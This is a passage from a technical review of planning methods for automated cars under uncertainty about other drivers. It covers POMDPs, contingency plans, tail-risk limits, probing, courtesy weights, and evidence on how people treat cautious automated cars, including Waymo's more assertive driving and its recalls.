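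Since the type is hidden, the car has to choose its action from its belief *b*. The value of a belief is the highest total reward the car can expect from it:

*V*(*b*) = maximum over *a* of [expected reward of *a* now + *γ* × expected *V*(*b*′)]

Here *b*′ is the car's belief after it has seen the driver's next reaction. If yielding and non-yielding drivers react differently to a move, seeing the reaction makes the car's next choice easy, which raises the expected *V*(*b*′). The advantage of edging over comes from this term, so a planner that could solve the equation would need no separate reward for learning about other drivers.

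POMDPs can rarely be solved exactly. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, point out that even those with a limited horizon probably have no efficient general solution method. Planners therefore search only part of the tree of possible actions and reactions. *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) shortens the search with a neural network that estimates how well things will go from a given belief, and stops searching early where the network's confidence is high. That confidence is corrected beforehand, because a confident but wrong estimate could end the search before it reaches a collision further along the branch. In simulated encounters with pedestrians whose destinations were hidden, HyPlan was much faster than other POMDP planners that search while driving.

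A popular shortcut called QMDP calculates how good each action would be for each possible driver type, then averages the results, weighted by the car's belief about the type. It assumes, in effect, that the type will be known after the next step, whatever the car does. In the merge, the estimated penalty for staying in lane one more second is therefore little more than 0.6, because QMDP assumes the car will know by then whether to merge or wait. But the other driver has little reason to react to a car that stays in its lane, so the belief may be unchanged a second later. The planner then makes the same choice again while the lane runs out.

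QMDP remains attractive because it is fast. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) uses it to run many calculations in parallel, treating other road users' future paths as the hidden state. The planner chooses among nine two-second manoeuvres, formed by shifting each of three possible paths sideways by −1, 0 or +1 metre. A one-metre shift towards the next lane could reveal a good deal about a driver there, but QMDP does not count the value of that information when scoring the manoeuvre. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead updates the belief at every node of the planning tree, so its plans can account for what the car may learn later.

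### Three lane changes on a simulated freeway

Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested how much these differences matter. Their simulated car entered the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway and had to reach the leftmost lane within a kilometre. The other drivers followed the IDM and MOBIL, with settings that ranged between timid and aggressive extremes adapted from Kesting and colleagues. The car could observe the other cars' positions and speeds exactly, but not their drivers' settings.

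No vehicle could crash in this simulation because the driver models always brake in time and the researchers removed any action that would have led the automated car into a collision. So they counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or dropped below 15 m/s. They compared five planners, running each 5,000 times at each of five weights on safety.

| Planner | Assumption about other drivers' settings | Result |
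|---|---|---|
| Normal drivers | Everyone has the same normal settings | Often reaches the lane, but with many unsafe runs |
| Random noise | Settings change at random at every step, so there is nothing to learn | Can be very safe, but never reaches the lane in more than 80% of runs |
| Mean estimate | Each driver has exactly the average settings in the current belief | Usually better than the first two, but still overconfident |
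| QMDP | Settings are uncertain now but known after one step | Better than the mean estimate |
| Full belief | Settings stay uncertain while the car keeps learning | Matches or beats QMDP |

Compared with the first two planners, the full-belief planner typically either halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by half. Averaging settings is risky because the average may not match any likely driver. If a driver is equally likely to have a time gap of 0.8 or 1.8 seconds, the mean-estimate planner prepares for a driver with a gap of 1.3 seconds.

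Putting more weight on safety sometimes increased the share of unsafe runs for the normal-drivers and mean-estimate planners, even though hard braking per kilometre went down. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute this to the more cautious car staying on the road longer, which leaves more time for events that its inaccurate model cannot predict.

The benefit of the full belief depended heavily on whether a driver's settings were correlated. When the settings were unrelated, the full-belief planner clearly beat QMDP, QMDP clearly beat the mean estimate, and all three fell well short of a planner that knew every driver's true settings. When a single aggressiveness number determined all the settings, the three came close to that ideal, because an easily observed setting such as desired speed revealed the rest. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and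 Kochenderfer, 2017) had already reported a similar pattern. Researchers know little about how strongly real drivers' habits are correlated, so it is hard to say how much worse a simpler planner would perform on a real freeway.

The researchers then gave the planners a wrong model of the drivers. Performance fell only gradually when the model was wrong about how closely the drivers' settings were related. Assuming too wide a range of settings did almost no harm, but assuming too narrow a range lowered performance considerably, even relative to a planner given the true settings. In the widest case, the drivers' time gaps ran from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, while the model covered only 1 to 2. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore recommend starting with a range wider than the designers think is right.

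This advice helps with a driver who has unusual settings, but not with one who follows a different rule. Every simulated driver still followed the IDM and MOBIL, and neither formula includes a driver who speeds up to keep the automated car out. A planner that meets such a driver has a misspecified model, meaning that none of its possible driver types behaves like the real person, and changing the range of time gaps won't correct that.

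### Contingency plans

A contingency plan has a shared first part and separate continuations for different things the other driver may do. Edging over and then merging or dropping back is a small one. *RACP* (2024) gives the usual cost formula:

total cost = cost of shared part + sum over intents of (probability of intent × cost of its continuation)

The branching time is the moment when the continuations separate. Until then, the car has to follow a path that it can continue safely whatever the other driver intends. If the continuations separate immediately, the car has to pick one right away, usually the one for the most likely intent. If they never separate, the car needs a single plan that is acceptable for every intent.

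Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, combined contingency plans with game theory. For each intent the other person might have, their planner calculates both the car's continuation and that person's response. To estimate when the plan should branch, the planner simulates how people with each intent would move and how the car's belief about their intent would change as it watched them. It sets the branching time to the first moment when the car would be nearly certain of the intent in every case.

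With two possible intents, their threshold for "nearly certain" corresponds to a belief of about 96%, which may be too low for some decisions. With the merge costs above and a belief of 96%, merging at once has an expected cost of 4, compared with 1.2 for edging over.

Simulations tested the contingency planner with a jaywalking pedestrian who might turn back, and with a highway driver who might change lanes while the automated car overtook. Each test used 70 starting positions and five assumptions about how predictably people move. A planner that acted on the most likely intent and one that assumed constant speeds both failed significantly more often than the contingency planner. The contingency planner and one that never updated its belief about intent each failed in fewer than 1% of runs, but the contingency planner scored better on the planning objective.

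In example runs where the person's first movements pointed to the wrong intent, the likeliest-intent planner committed to that intent and collided. The fixed-belief planner braked hard and accelerated only when the intent was clear. The contingency planner planned for the intent to become clear soon, so it avoided the excessive braking and stayed safe.

The planner's better results depended on a good estimate of the branching time. A version that always assumed the intent would be clear after one step did worse, and a version given the true branching time did better. The test also favored the planner because the simulated people behaved as its game model predicted and always had one of the two intents it considered.

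Several drivers may reveal their intents at different times. Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, let the plan branch at a separate time for each person. They simulated a robot passing two people, one behind the other, 100 times with each method. Success rose from 66% with a single branching time to 94% with several. In the 62 runs that both methods completed, the new one reduced the total penalty the planner minimizes by 15% and changes in the controls by 26%. The method with a single branching time succeeded in four runs where the new one failed.

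Most failures happened when the second encounter followed closely after the first. Sometimes the robot had slowed too much and had no feasible way past. In other cases the solver stopped before its separate continuations agreed on a shared first part, and the robot came too close to someone. Average computing time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per step, but each simulation step lasted only 0.2 seconds. A harder test with four drivers whose intents were uncertain, and therefore 16 combinations of intents, took a median of 2.14 seconds per step. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes real-time use among many vehicles as difficult.

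### Limits on the worst outcomes

A move with an acceptable average cost can still, on rare occasions, end in disaster. Suppose the merging car edges over and misreads 10% of non-yielding drivers. The expected cost is 2.8, still well below the 5 for waiting, but 1.25% of attempts end at a cost of 100.

A planner can limit such outcomes by using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Waiting has a CVaR of 5. Edging over has a CVaR of 29.5, because its worst 5% consists of the 1.25% of attempts that cost 100 and another 3.75% that cost 6. A planner that rejects any move with a CVaR above 20 would therefore wait. If the car misread only 5% of non-yielding drivers, the CVaR of edging over would fall to about 18, and the car could edge over.

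*RACP* adds a risk measure to its contingency formula, so the planner does not rely on averages alone. *CoPlanner* (2025) generates possible futures with a diffusion model and scores each plan by a plain average over them, so one disastrous future in a large batch has little effect on the score.

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* simulates 100 futures and limits the average cost of the worst five. This works for fairly common dangers, but a one-in-a-thousand event has about a 90% chance of appearing in none of the 100 futures.

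Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, make the limit stricter when the car knows less about the driver. They average the safety margin, such as the distance to a collision, over the worst 5% of predicted cases and require

average margin in the worst cases ≥ basic margin + *κ* × variance of the driver estimate

where *κ* sets how much extra margin uncertainty adds. The planner can still break this limit if it accepts a penalty. The method also assumes that the driver's characteristic stays fixed, so the variance never increases and the extra margin can only shrink during an encounter. If an attentive driver picks up a phone halfway through the merge, nothing in the formula restores the margin.

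A limit calculated from the planner's belief can fail when that belief is wrong. If the planner assigns a probability of 0.9999 to the other driver yielding, merging at once has a CVaR of just 0.2, because even the worst 5% of cases consists almost entirely of drivers who yield. The move would pass any reasonable limit, although its true expected cost is 12.5. This is a reason to add limits outside the planner that do not depend on its belief.

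### Probing

If a planner cannot solve the full POMDP, its designers can still get it to probe for a driver's type by adding a reward for learning. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H*(*b*) = −sum over types of *b*(type) × log₂ *b*(type)

With two types, entropy is 1 bit at a belief of 50%, 0.54 bits at 87.5% and close to zero near certainty. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, reward the car at each step with

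*H*(belief before) − *H*(belief after) + *λ* × driving reward

where *λ* sets the weight of ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions. The planner predicts how each type would react to a possible move and favours moves that would make the reactions differ most.

This reward is a substitute for calculating what the information is worth. It is largest when the car considers two types equally likely, even if knowing the type would not change what the car does next. A car that already plans to merge behind gains nothing by finding out whether the driver would have let it in ahead, but the formula still rewards it for finding out.

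Sadigh and colleagues tried to distinguish attentive drivers from distracted ones, though attention is more a momentary state than a driving style. They modelled a distracted driver as someone who gives less weight to avoiding collisions. The automated car probed drivers by nudging towards a car in the next lane, braking in front of a car behind it, or inching into an intersection. In simulations with drivers who followed the model exactly, probing identified the driver's state more accurately than passive observation did.

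Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. In both conditions, the car's belief about the driver was again more accurate when it probed. Across all runs, with and without probing, the car assigned an average probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. As the car learned that a driver was distracted, it returned to its lane, braked less sharply, or backed away from the intersection.

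The study is reasonable evidence that a probe can distinguish two very different states of attention. But the researchers told participants which state to be in, and the difference between playing a phone game and paying full attention is much larger than most differences between drivers. The reported statistical certainty is implausibly high for eight people, probably because the analysis treated successive moments of the same encounter as separate evidence. The researchers measured how accurate the car's belief about the driver was but did not test whether the car drove more safely.

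*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering* combines the reward for learning with a second one for steering the driver towards cooperative behaviour, and adds the tail-risk limit described above. It compares this planner with three others in 500 simulated runs each of a lane merge and an intersection without signals:

| Planner | Merge success | Time to merge (s) | Intersection success | Time to cross (s) |
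|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and influences, but has no risk limit | 82% | 6.80 | 78% | 8.02 |
| Limits risk, but does not probe | 87% | 4.72 | 84% | 5.78 |
| Probes using several predicted paths | 92% | 5.25 | 88% | 6.80 |
| Probes, influences and limits tail risk | 96% | 2.03 | 94% | 4.14 |

The planner that did not probe was faster and succeeded more often than the one that probed without a risk limit, so probing alone does not explain the good result. The best planner left the smallest gaps, averaging 7.6 metres in the merge compared with 8.1 to 9.8 for the others. The paper describes this as a deliberate choice for efficiency. The best planner sometimes crashed or failed to finish in dense, fast traffic, where there was little room for a useful probe. The main weakness of the test is that the simulated humans reacted predictably to every probe.

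Wang and colleagues also address when the car should stop probing. They define clarity as 1/(1 + variance of the driver estimate) and penalise plans that leave clarity low. Halving the variance from 1 to 0.5 raises clarity from 0.50 to 0.67, but halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises clarity only from 0.83 to 0.91. The incentive to probe therefore fades as the car learns, without a fixed stopping point. Under their assumptions, they prove that the performance the planner gives up for information cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the remaining uncertainty, apart from errors in solving the optimisation.

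They also used a merge and an intersection, and ran each planner 500 times in each. Their planner succeeded in 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of crossings, and collided in 1.2% and 1.4%. A planner built on Sadigh and colleagues' 2018 version of probing collided in 3.0% and 3.2%, and one that limited tail risk without learning about the driver collided in 3.2% and 3.8%.

The closest competing planner, which also learns about the driver from the effects of its own moves, collided in 1.4% of merges. That is seven collisions in 500 runs, compared with six for Wang and colleagues' planner, so the test cannot show which is safer. The competing planner was also quicker in both scenarios, even though it ran with its published settings while the researchers tuned most of the others for the test. Wang and colleagues' planner took longer to plan each step than the 0.1 seconds the step lasted, averaging 0.32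 seconds in merges and 0.65 seconds at the intersection.

They learned more by removing parts of their own planner, over 2,880 runs with different levels of uncertainty, sensor noise and driver aggressiveness:

| Version of the planner | Success | Collisions | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the mean estimate as the truth | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 |
| Fixed tail-risk margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 |
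| Probing, without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 |
| Probing with the adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 |

Treating the mean estimate as the truth was fast but dangerous, much as in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's freeway test. The version with a fixed margin had the fewest collisions but was the slowest. In these simulations, probing mainly helped the car finish the manoeuvre and save time. It did not make the car safer than being cautious did.

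### Risk to the other driver

A probe imposes some risk on a driver who never agreed to take part. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would accept such probes. Braking in front of someone to find out whether they are distracted is the hardest probe to defend, because a distracted driver is the least able to respond. The researchers' car brakes less once the driver seems distracted, but it has to start braking before it can infer this.

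The best argument for probing is that human drivers do it too, edging towards a lane to see who will make room. An automated car that never does this may end up stopped at the end of its own lane. This argument supports edging over in a merge, where the car needs to change lanes anyway, but it is a weak reason to brake on an open road, where the car could have kept driving.

The merge calculation also leaves out the other driver's costs. Edging over lowers the automated car's cost by about 3.4 units compared with waiting. If the move startles the other driver into braking, and this adds more than 3.4 units to that driver's cost, waiting has the lower total cost, assuming that waiting adds nothing to the driver's cost. Neither of the 2026 papers separately reports how hard the other driver had to brake, so their results cannot establish which move usually has the lower total cost.

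### When a probe changes the driver's behaviour

*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* notes that drivers slow down partly because a car is nudging into their lane. Their slowing is therefore weak evidence of how they would have driven otherwise. This matters less for the merge itself, which depends on how the driver responds to a car that is edging over, and the automated car observes that response. Bayes' rule correctly updates the estimate of the driver's type as long as the software has accurate probabilities for how each type reacts to that move.

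The car's inference goes wrong if its own move changes the driver's type. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver's internal state stays fixed, but mention that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car probes. In an example merge from *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering*, the most likely type shifts from aggressive to neutral to cooperative as the car keeps probing and the driver gives way. The final label may describe someone who yielded under pressure and might not make room unprompted at the next on-ramp. At the intersection, the driver yields because the probes make the car look committed to crossing first. The planner has separate rewards for learning and for influence, so its success rate does not show how much each contributed.

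A probe can also produce a reaction that only looks like yielding. Some people in the simplified merge described earlier braked briefly, then accelerated and went first. If a nudge startles a driver into doing this, the car may complete the merge just as the gap closes. Edging over loses its advantage once the car misreads 29% of non-yielding drivers, and these drivers count towards that share. Better sensors would not help, because the car would have measured the braking correctly.

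Drivers may eventually learn what a nudge means, as people adapted to the leader-follower car in Sagheb and colleagues' experiments. Sadigh and colleagues' car drops back when a driver seems not to have noticed it, so a driver can go first by deliberately ignoring the nudge, and the car would then record that driver as distracted.

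## Courtesy and assertiveness

A planner that considers only the benefit to its own car will edge into a lane whenever it predicts a gain, however hard the driver behind has to brake. Designers can correct this by making the planner also consider that driver's inconvenience, but they then have to decide what counts as inconvenience and how much weight to give it. A very considerate car can hold up traffic, and other people may learn to push past it.

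### The courtesy term

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that selfish goals caused little trouble until planners improved. Predict-then-act cars stay out of everyone's way, but leader-follower cars with the same selfish goals cut people off. Their remedy is an extra term in the car's cost:

total cost = own cost + *λ* × inconvenience

inconvenience = driver's cost under the car's plan − driver's cost in the baseline (or zero, if the result is negative)

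Here *λ* is the courtesy weight. The baseline is the lowest cost the driver could have had if the automated car had acted in some other specified way. As in other leader-follower planning, the car calculates both the driver's cost and the baseline from a model of the driver's costs.

In the merge, edging over cost the automated car about 3.4 less than waiting. Suppose edging over also makes the other driver brake, at a cost of 2 to that driver, and waiting costs that driver nothing. The car then edges over at a courtesy weight of *λ* = 1 but waits at *λ* = 2, with the switch at about *λ* = 1.7.

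Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. When both vehicles started at the equivalent of 8.5 metres per second, a selfish car merged into a small gap and the human braked. With a higher courtesy weight, the car left a larger gap, and at the highest weight the human had enough room to hold a steady speed. When both started slightly faster, the selfish car accelerated and cut in, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind. In a left turn across the path of an oncoming driver, the selfish car turned at once and forced the driver to brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection.

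A merge that lets the other driver hold a steady speed also works if that driver never notices the automated car. A high courtesy weight may therefore partly protect against a wrong guess about who will yield. The simulations did not test this, because the human in them always responded as the planner predicted. The planner also planned only one second ahead, so it did not account for any braking the driver would have to do after that.

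### How the baseline changes what counts as inconvenience

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines: the automated car is absent, the car does whatever helps the human driver most, or the car carries on as it was. In the merges and the left turn, all three give the same result because the driver would have continued undisturbed under each one.

They produce different results when a human driver wants to turn right into the path of an automated car going straight from the left. In an invented example, the driver's penalty is 4 for waiting and 0 for turning first, the car's penalty for slowing down is 3, and *λ* is 1.

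| Baseline | Driver's baseline cost | Total cost if the car goes first | Total cost if the car slows | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 0 | 4 | 3 | Slows |
| Car helps | 0 | 4 | 3 | Slows |
| Car carries on | 4 | 0 | 3 | Goes first |

The simulated cars made the same choices. If the baseline is that the car carries on, the driver was going to wait anyway, so the car adds no inconvenience by going first. Slowing down would help the driver, but the formula doesn't count improvements over the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this with the psychological finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains. MOBIL's politeness factor, by contrast, counts the followers' gains as well as their losses.

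They also argue that subtracting a baseline keeps the car from becoming too cautious about costs it did not cause. This works only if the car could leave the driver better off than the baseline. No plan can do that when the baseline is a car that helps the driver as much as possible, so the subtraction takes the same amount off every plan and does not change which plan has the lowest cost. The car then behaves exactly as if its designers had added the driver's whole cost to its own.

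The "carries on" baseline has a different weakness. The planner recalculates every tenth of a second and compares each new plan with a continuation of what the car was just doing. Once the car has begun to cut in, continuing to cut in becomes the baseline and counts as no inconvenience. To judge a whole merge, a designer would have to fix the baseline at the start of the merge.

A generous baseline can also produce strange behaviour when more than two vehicles are involved. In one simulation, the automated car had to enter the lane of an oncoming human driver to get around an obstacle, while a third vehicle followed the automated car. The automated car was courteous only to the human. With a high enough courtesy weight, it backed up to block the third vehicle until the human had passed. Sun and colleagues call this behaviour collaborative but admit it may not be practical on a real road.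 They leave open how a car should be courteous to several people whose interests conflict.

### Whether human drivers are courteous

If people already drive courteously, designers could learn the courtesy weight from recordings. Sun and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to fit models with and without the courtesy term to 100 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, then compared both models with 53 other lane changes. The model with the courtesy term produced paths closer to the real ones and left larger gaps for the driver behind.

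An extra term nearly always improves the fit to the training data, so the result on the 53 unseen lane changes is more informative. Even that result does not separate courtesy from other explanations. When the researchers added the term, the learned weight on keeping to the speed limit fell about a hundredfold and the weight on avoiding jerky acceleration rose about as much, so some of the improvement may come from smoother driving. A driver may also leave a larger gap out of self-interest, to avoid being hit from behind.

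Even a perfect estimate of how much weight human drivers give courtesy would not determine how much a car should give it. Sun and colleagues warn that designers may not want a car to copy human driving, and suggest giving courtesy more weight than people do, particularly when the car has no passengers.

### Courtesy and certainty about the other driver

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, add a reward for confidence about what the other driver will do. Their planner assigns a probability to each response the driver might make, and confidence is the gap between the two highest probabilities. For example, confidence is 0.1 if the two most likely responses have probabilities of 50% and 40%, and 0.92 if they have probabilities of 95% and 3%.

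They also measure courtesy differently, by how much the automated car's plan changes the probabilities of the other driver's actions compared with an empty road. This is close to the "car absent" baseline, but it counts every change in the driver's behaviour, including changes the driver would welcome.

To see what each reward does alone, they simulated an automated car entering an American roundabout with another car already in it. They measured the average distance between the cars and the time until one of them passed the point where their paths met.

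| The automated car cares only about | Average distance (m) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own interests | 8.74 | 4.63 |
| Courtesy | 10.26 | 4.38 |
| Confidence | 5.74 | 5.24 |

The courteous car was the quickest because it sped up to clear the way when it was ahead and otherwise braked early to let the other car through. The car that optimized only for confidence did nearly the reverse. It slowed down to block a car behind it and chased a car in front, since a driver with few options is easy to predict.

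The same problem could arise in any planner that rewards certainty, including those that probe. A planner can become more certain by learning about a driver or by boxing the driver in, and a simple reward for certainty does not distinguish the two. The timing result is weaker evidence because the simulation gave the other car exact information about what the automated car would do. Real drivers have to guess, and may hesitate when someone slows to let them in.

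Wang and colleagues also estimated which of the three motives dominated in real drivers at different moments. Courtesy dominated 49% of the time for drivers waiting to enter a roundabout with stop signs, compared with 31% at an American roundabout with yield signs and 14% at a German one. They attribute the difference between the American and German yield-sign roundabouts to culture, but they had only 25 pairs of cars from one and 26 from the other. The stop-sign figure is also hard to interpret because the method classifies legally required stops as courteous.

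### Setting the car's own social value orientation

Designers can replace the separate courtesy weight with a social value orientation, the angle that earlier sections used to describe human drivers. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses this angle, *φ*, to weight the courtesy term against the car's own cost. It allows angles from 0° to 45°, so the courtesy weight, tan *φ*, cannot exceed 1. A car with that limit would still edge over in the merge example, where the car switched to waiting at a weight of 1.7, or about 59°.

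Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, used angles up to 90° for a car approaching pedestrians. They wanted the car to yield where necessary, and trained its policy by reinforcement learning so that it would not have to solve a game while driving. In simulation, the car learned to stop early to make crossing easier, which they call short-stopping.

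Choosing the angle is as hard as choosing *λ*. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* reports that the best angle for traffic as a whole lies somewhere between pure egoism and pure altruism. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that automated cars should do the cooperating because people vary so much in how altruistic they are. Both papers score the outcome by rewards their designers chose, such as the distance travelled by all vehicles. An automated car that slows to let someone merge also slows the cars behind it, so the best angle depends on which vehicles the reward includes.

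### The case for assertiveness

A passive car also causes problems, mostly for people its planner may not be considering. Letting a driver in helps that driver but delays everyone queuing behind the car. Wang and colleagues note that cars that stop unnecessarily may also get hit from behind. Motorcycles ran into two Zoox test vehicles that braked unexpectedly, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025).

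Polite driving can also be hard to read. In *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), a virtual-reality study set on a small Korean street, participants said they needed more time to tell whether an automated car was yielding when it stopped slowly. A car that creeps towards a crossing out of caution may leave both sides waiting.

The remaining argument is that people will take advantage of a car that always gives way. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses encounters between pedestrians and cars at a crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but neither wants a collision. A pedestrian normally hesitates because the driver might be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* explains that an automated car removes this doubt, provided it has enough distance to brake. The pedestrian can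 then step out whenever it suits them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pedestrian assigns a value of 1 to crossing first and −1,000 to being hit. Crossing is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 0.1%. If human drivers fail to stop 1% of the time and automated cars 0.01%, the pedestrian waits for human drivers and walks out in front of automated cars. An operator cannot fully prevent this by making its cars less polite, because pedestrians can still rely on them to stop. Pedestrians would be deterred if they had good reason to believe a car would not stop, but no operator could defend such a car.

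### Whether people do exploit cautious cars

Millard-Ball's result comes from a model, though later papers sometimes cite it as if it came from observing pedestrians. Surveys are consistent with it. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian questionnaire in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers, and also considered such crossings less risky. But people may not act on intentions they state in a questionnaire, and some participants in *Gentlemen on the Road* said they had crossed more carefully because they were unsure the car would yield.

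*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a field test with 18 drivers on a quiet Dutch road. The same professional drove the same test car in every run. In some runs, the car had a fake lidar on the roof and a "self-driving" sticker, and he kept his hands low on the wheel. As the car approached at 40 km/h, each participant lowered a hand at the last moment they would have been willing to pull out in front of it.

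Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car appeared to be automated. Nine of them later heard favourable information about how such cars behave, and their average smallest acceptable gap fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6. After overtaking the car, they also pulled back in 1.3 seconds ahead of it instead of 1.7. Unfavourable information made no significant difference, perhaps because participants could see a person in the driver's seat.

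The car drove in much the same way in every run, so the difference must come from what people believed about it. The difference appeared only where the test car was behind and would have had to react. When participants were following the car and had to keep the distance themselves, they behaved the same whether or not it looked automated. This fits the idea that people rely partly on a car they trust to avoid a crash. However, nobody pulled out in front of the car, and a gap of 7.6 seconds at 40 km/h is about 84 metres, so these gaps were hardly dangerous.

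Simulator studies have produced conflicting results. Soni and colleagues cite one by Trende and others in which 17 drivers under time pressure were more likely to turn in front of an automated car. Some of the same researchers later ran a similar test, reported in *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Unni, Trende and colleagues, 2022). Thirteen people each made left turns at 100 intersections, with a small bonus for finishing on time. The researchers told them that the automated cars drove defensively and braked faster, though all the cars followed the same rules. The drivers' safety margins did not differ significantly, but their choices varied less in front of automated cars, which suggests that they felt surer about those cars.

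Some aggressive behaviour towards automated cars may come from unease rather than calculation. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) reports a web-based experiment with 36 drivers, in which aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to act aggressively towards automated cars and also felt more anxious and less comfortable around them. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* reports that more than 90% of drivers in a simulator changed their behaviour among automated cars, but in different ways.

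In the largest study, *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched Waymo's published recordings of real traffic for moments when a human driver moved into the lane just ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 such cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of nearby human drivers.

| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of human drivers |
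|---|---|---|
| Median gap (m) | 7.58 | 9.57 |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in (km/h) | 51.7 | 37.7 |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind (km/h) | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Drivers cutting in left about two metres less in front of the Waymo car, and the difference remained when the researchers compared only cut-ins at similar traffic speeds. The researchers suggest that drivers may deliberately exploit a car that won't block them, or may have come to believe that its smooth braking makes a shorter gap safe.

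Speed may be another reason. The cars that cut in front of the Waymo car were typically moving faster than it was, so they were pulling away and needed less room. Alhuraish and colleagues treat the larger speed difference as evidence that drivers expected the Waymo car to accommodate them, but matching for traffic speed does not remove the effect of that difference on the gap. They also acknowledge that the Waymo car may have created opportunities to cut in by tending to leave a longer gap ahead.

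The most dangerous gaps, those under five metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo car, but they should have been more common if drivers were simply bullying it. Fewer very short and very long gaps would fit drivers who are surer of what the car will do, much like the reduced variation in Unni and colleagues' simulator. There is fairly good evidence that people accept somewhat smaller gaps in front of cars they believe to be automated, but little measured evidence that they act with impunity.

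Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least two metres of extra buffer when a vehicle in the next lane might cut in. This would give the car more time to react, but their reasoning also implies that a longer gap may encourage more drivers to cut in.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

By late 2025, Waymo had decided that its cars were too passive and had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, *Wall Street Journal*). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company needed to do this to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive vehicles disrupt traffic.

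One regular passenger had avoided taking Waymo's cars downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She told Bindley that the cars now manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, perhaps better, though they sometimes pass other cars more closely than a person would.

People outside the cars were less pleased. A driver who saw two of the cars zigzag between lanes in a two-lane tunnel compared them to aggressive New York taxis. A pedestrian in a crosswalk was startled when a Waymo car began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front end. At a four-way stop, another Waymo car set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, and seconds later changed lanes without signalling.

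These anecdotes from a few residents do not show how often the cars inconvenience people, or whether they do so more than human drivers. Waymo reported far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, but the figure in Bindley's article does not separate the newer driving style from the older one. Ludwick did not say how Waymo made the change. Either a lower courtesy weight or better predictions of when people will make room would make cars drive this way.

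### Assertive driving and breaking the rules

Some of the residents' complaints are about assertiveness, which is readiness to take a gap in the expectation that others will adapt, while others are about breaking the law. In September 2025, police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo car that had made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. Residents also described a car that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely.

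A planner needs to treat assertiveness and lawbreaking differently. Taking a legal gap and making someone brake may be discourteous, and a higher courtesy weight would discourage it. Raising the weight would not discourage a car from rolling past a stop sign at an apparently empty intersection, because the courtesy term is zero when the car detects nobody to inconvenience. The law requires a stop partly to protect people the car has failed to detect, such as a cyclist.

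Stopped school buses are a more serious example. In December 2025 Waymo said it would recall its software because its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop fully for them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Reports of illegal passing continued, and International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a federal investigation into whether the fix worked. If no child is visible, passing the bus makes no one worse off in the planner's model, so only a rule that applies regardless of the forecast would stop the car.

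Rules can conflict, however. Ludwick gives the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane on a street with a double yellow line. The law forbids both crossing the line and obstructing traffic, and Waymo's cars now go around the truck, as a person would. A planner that never crossed the line would be stuck behind the truck, while one that treated the line as just another factor to weigh might cross it to avoid a small delay.

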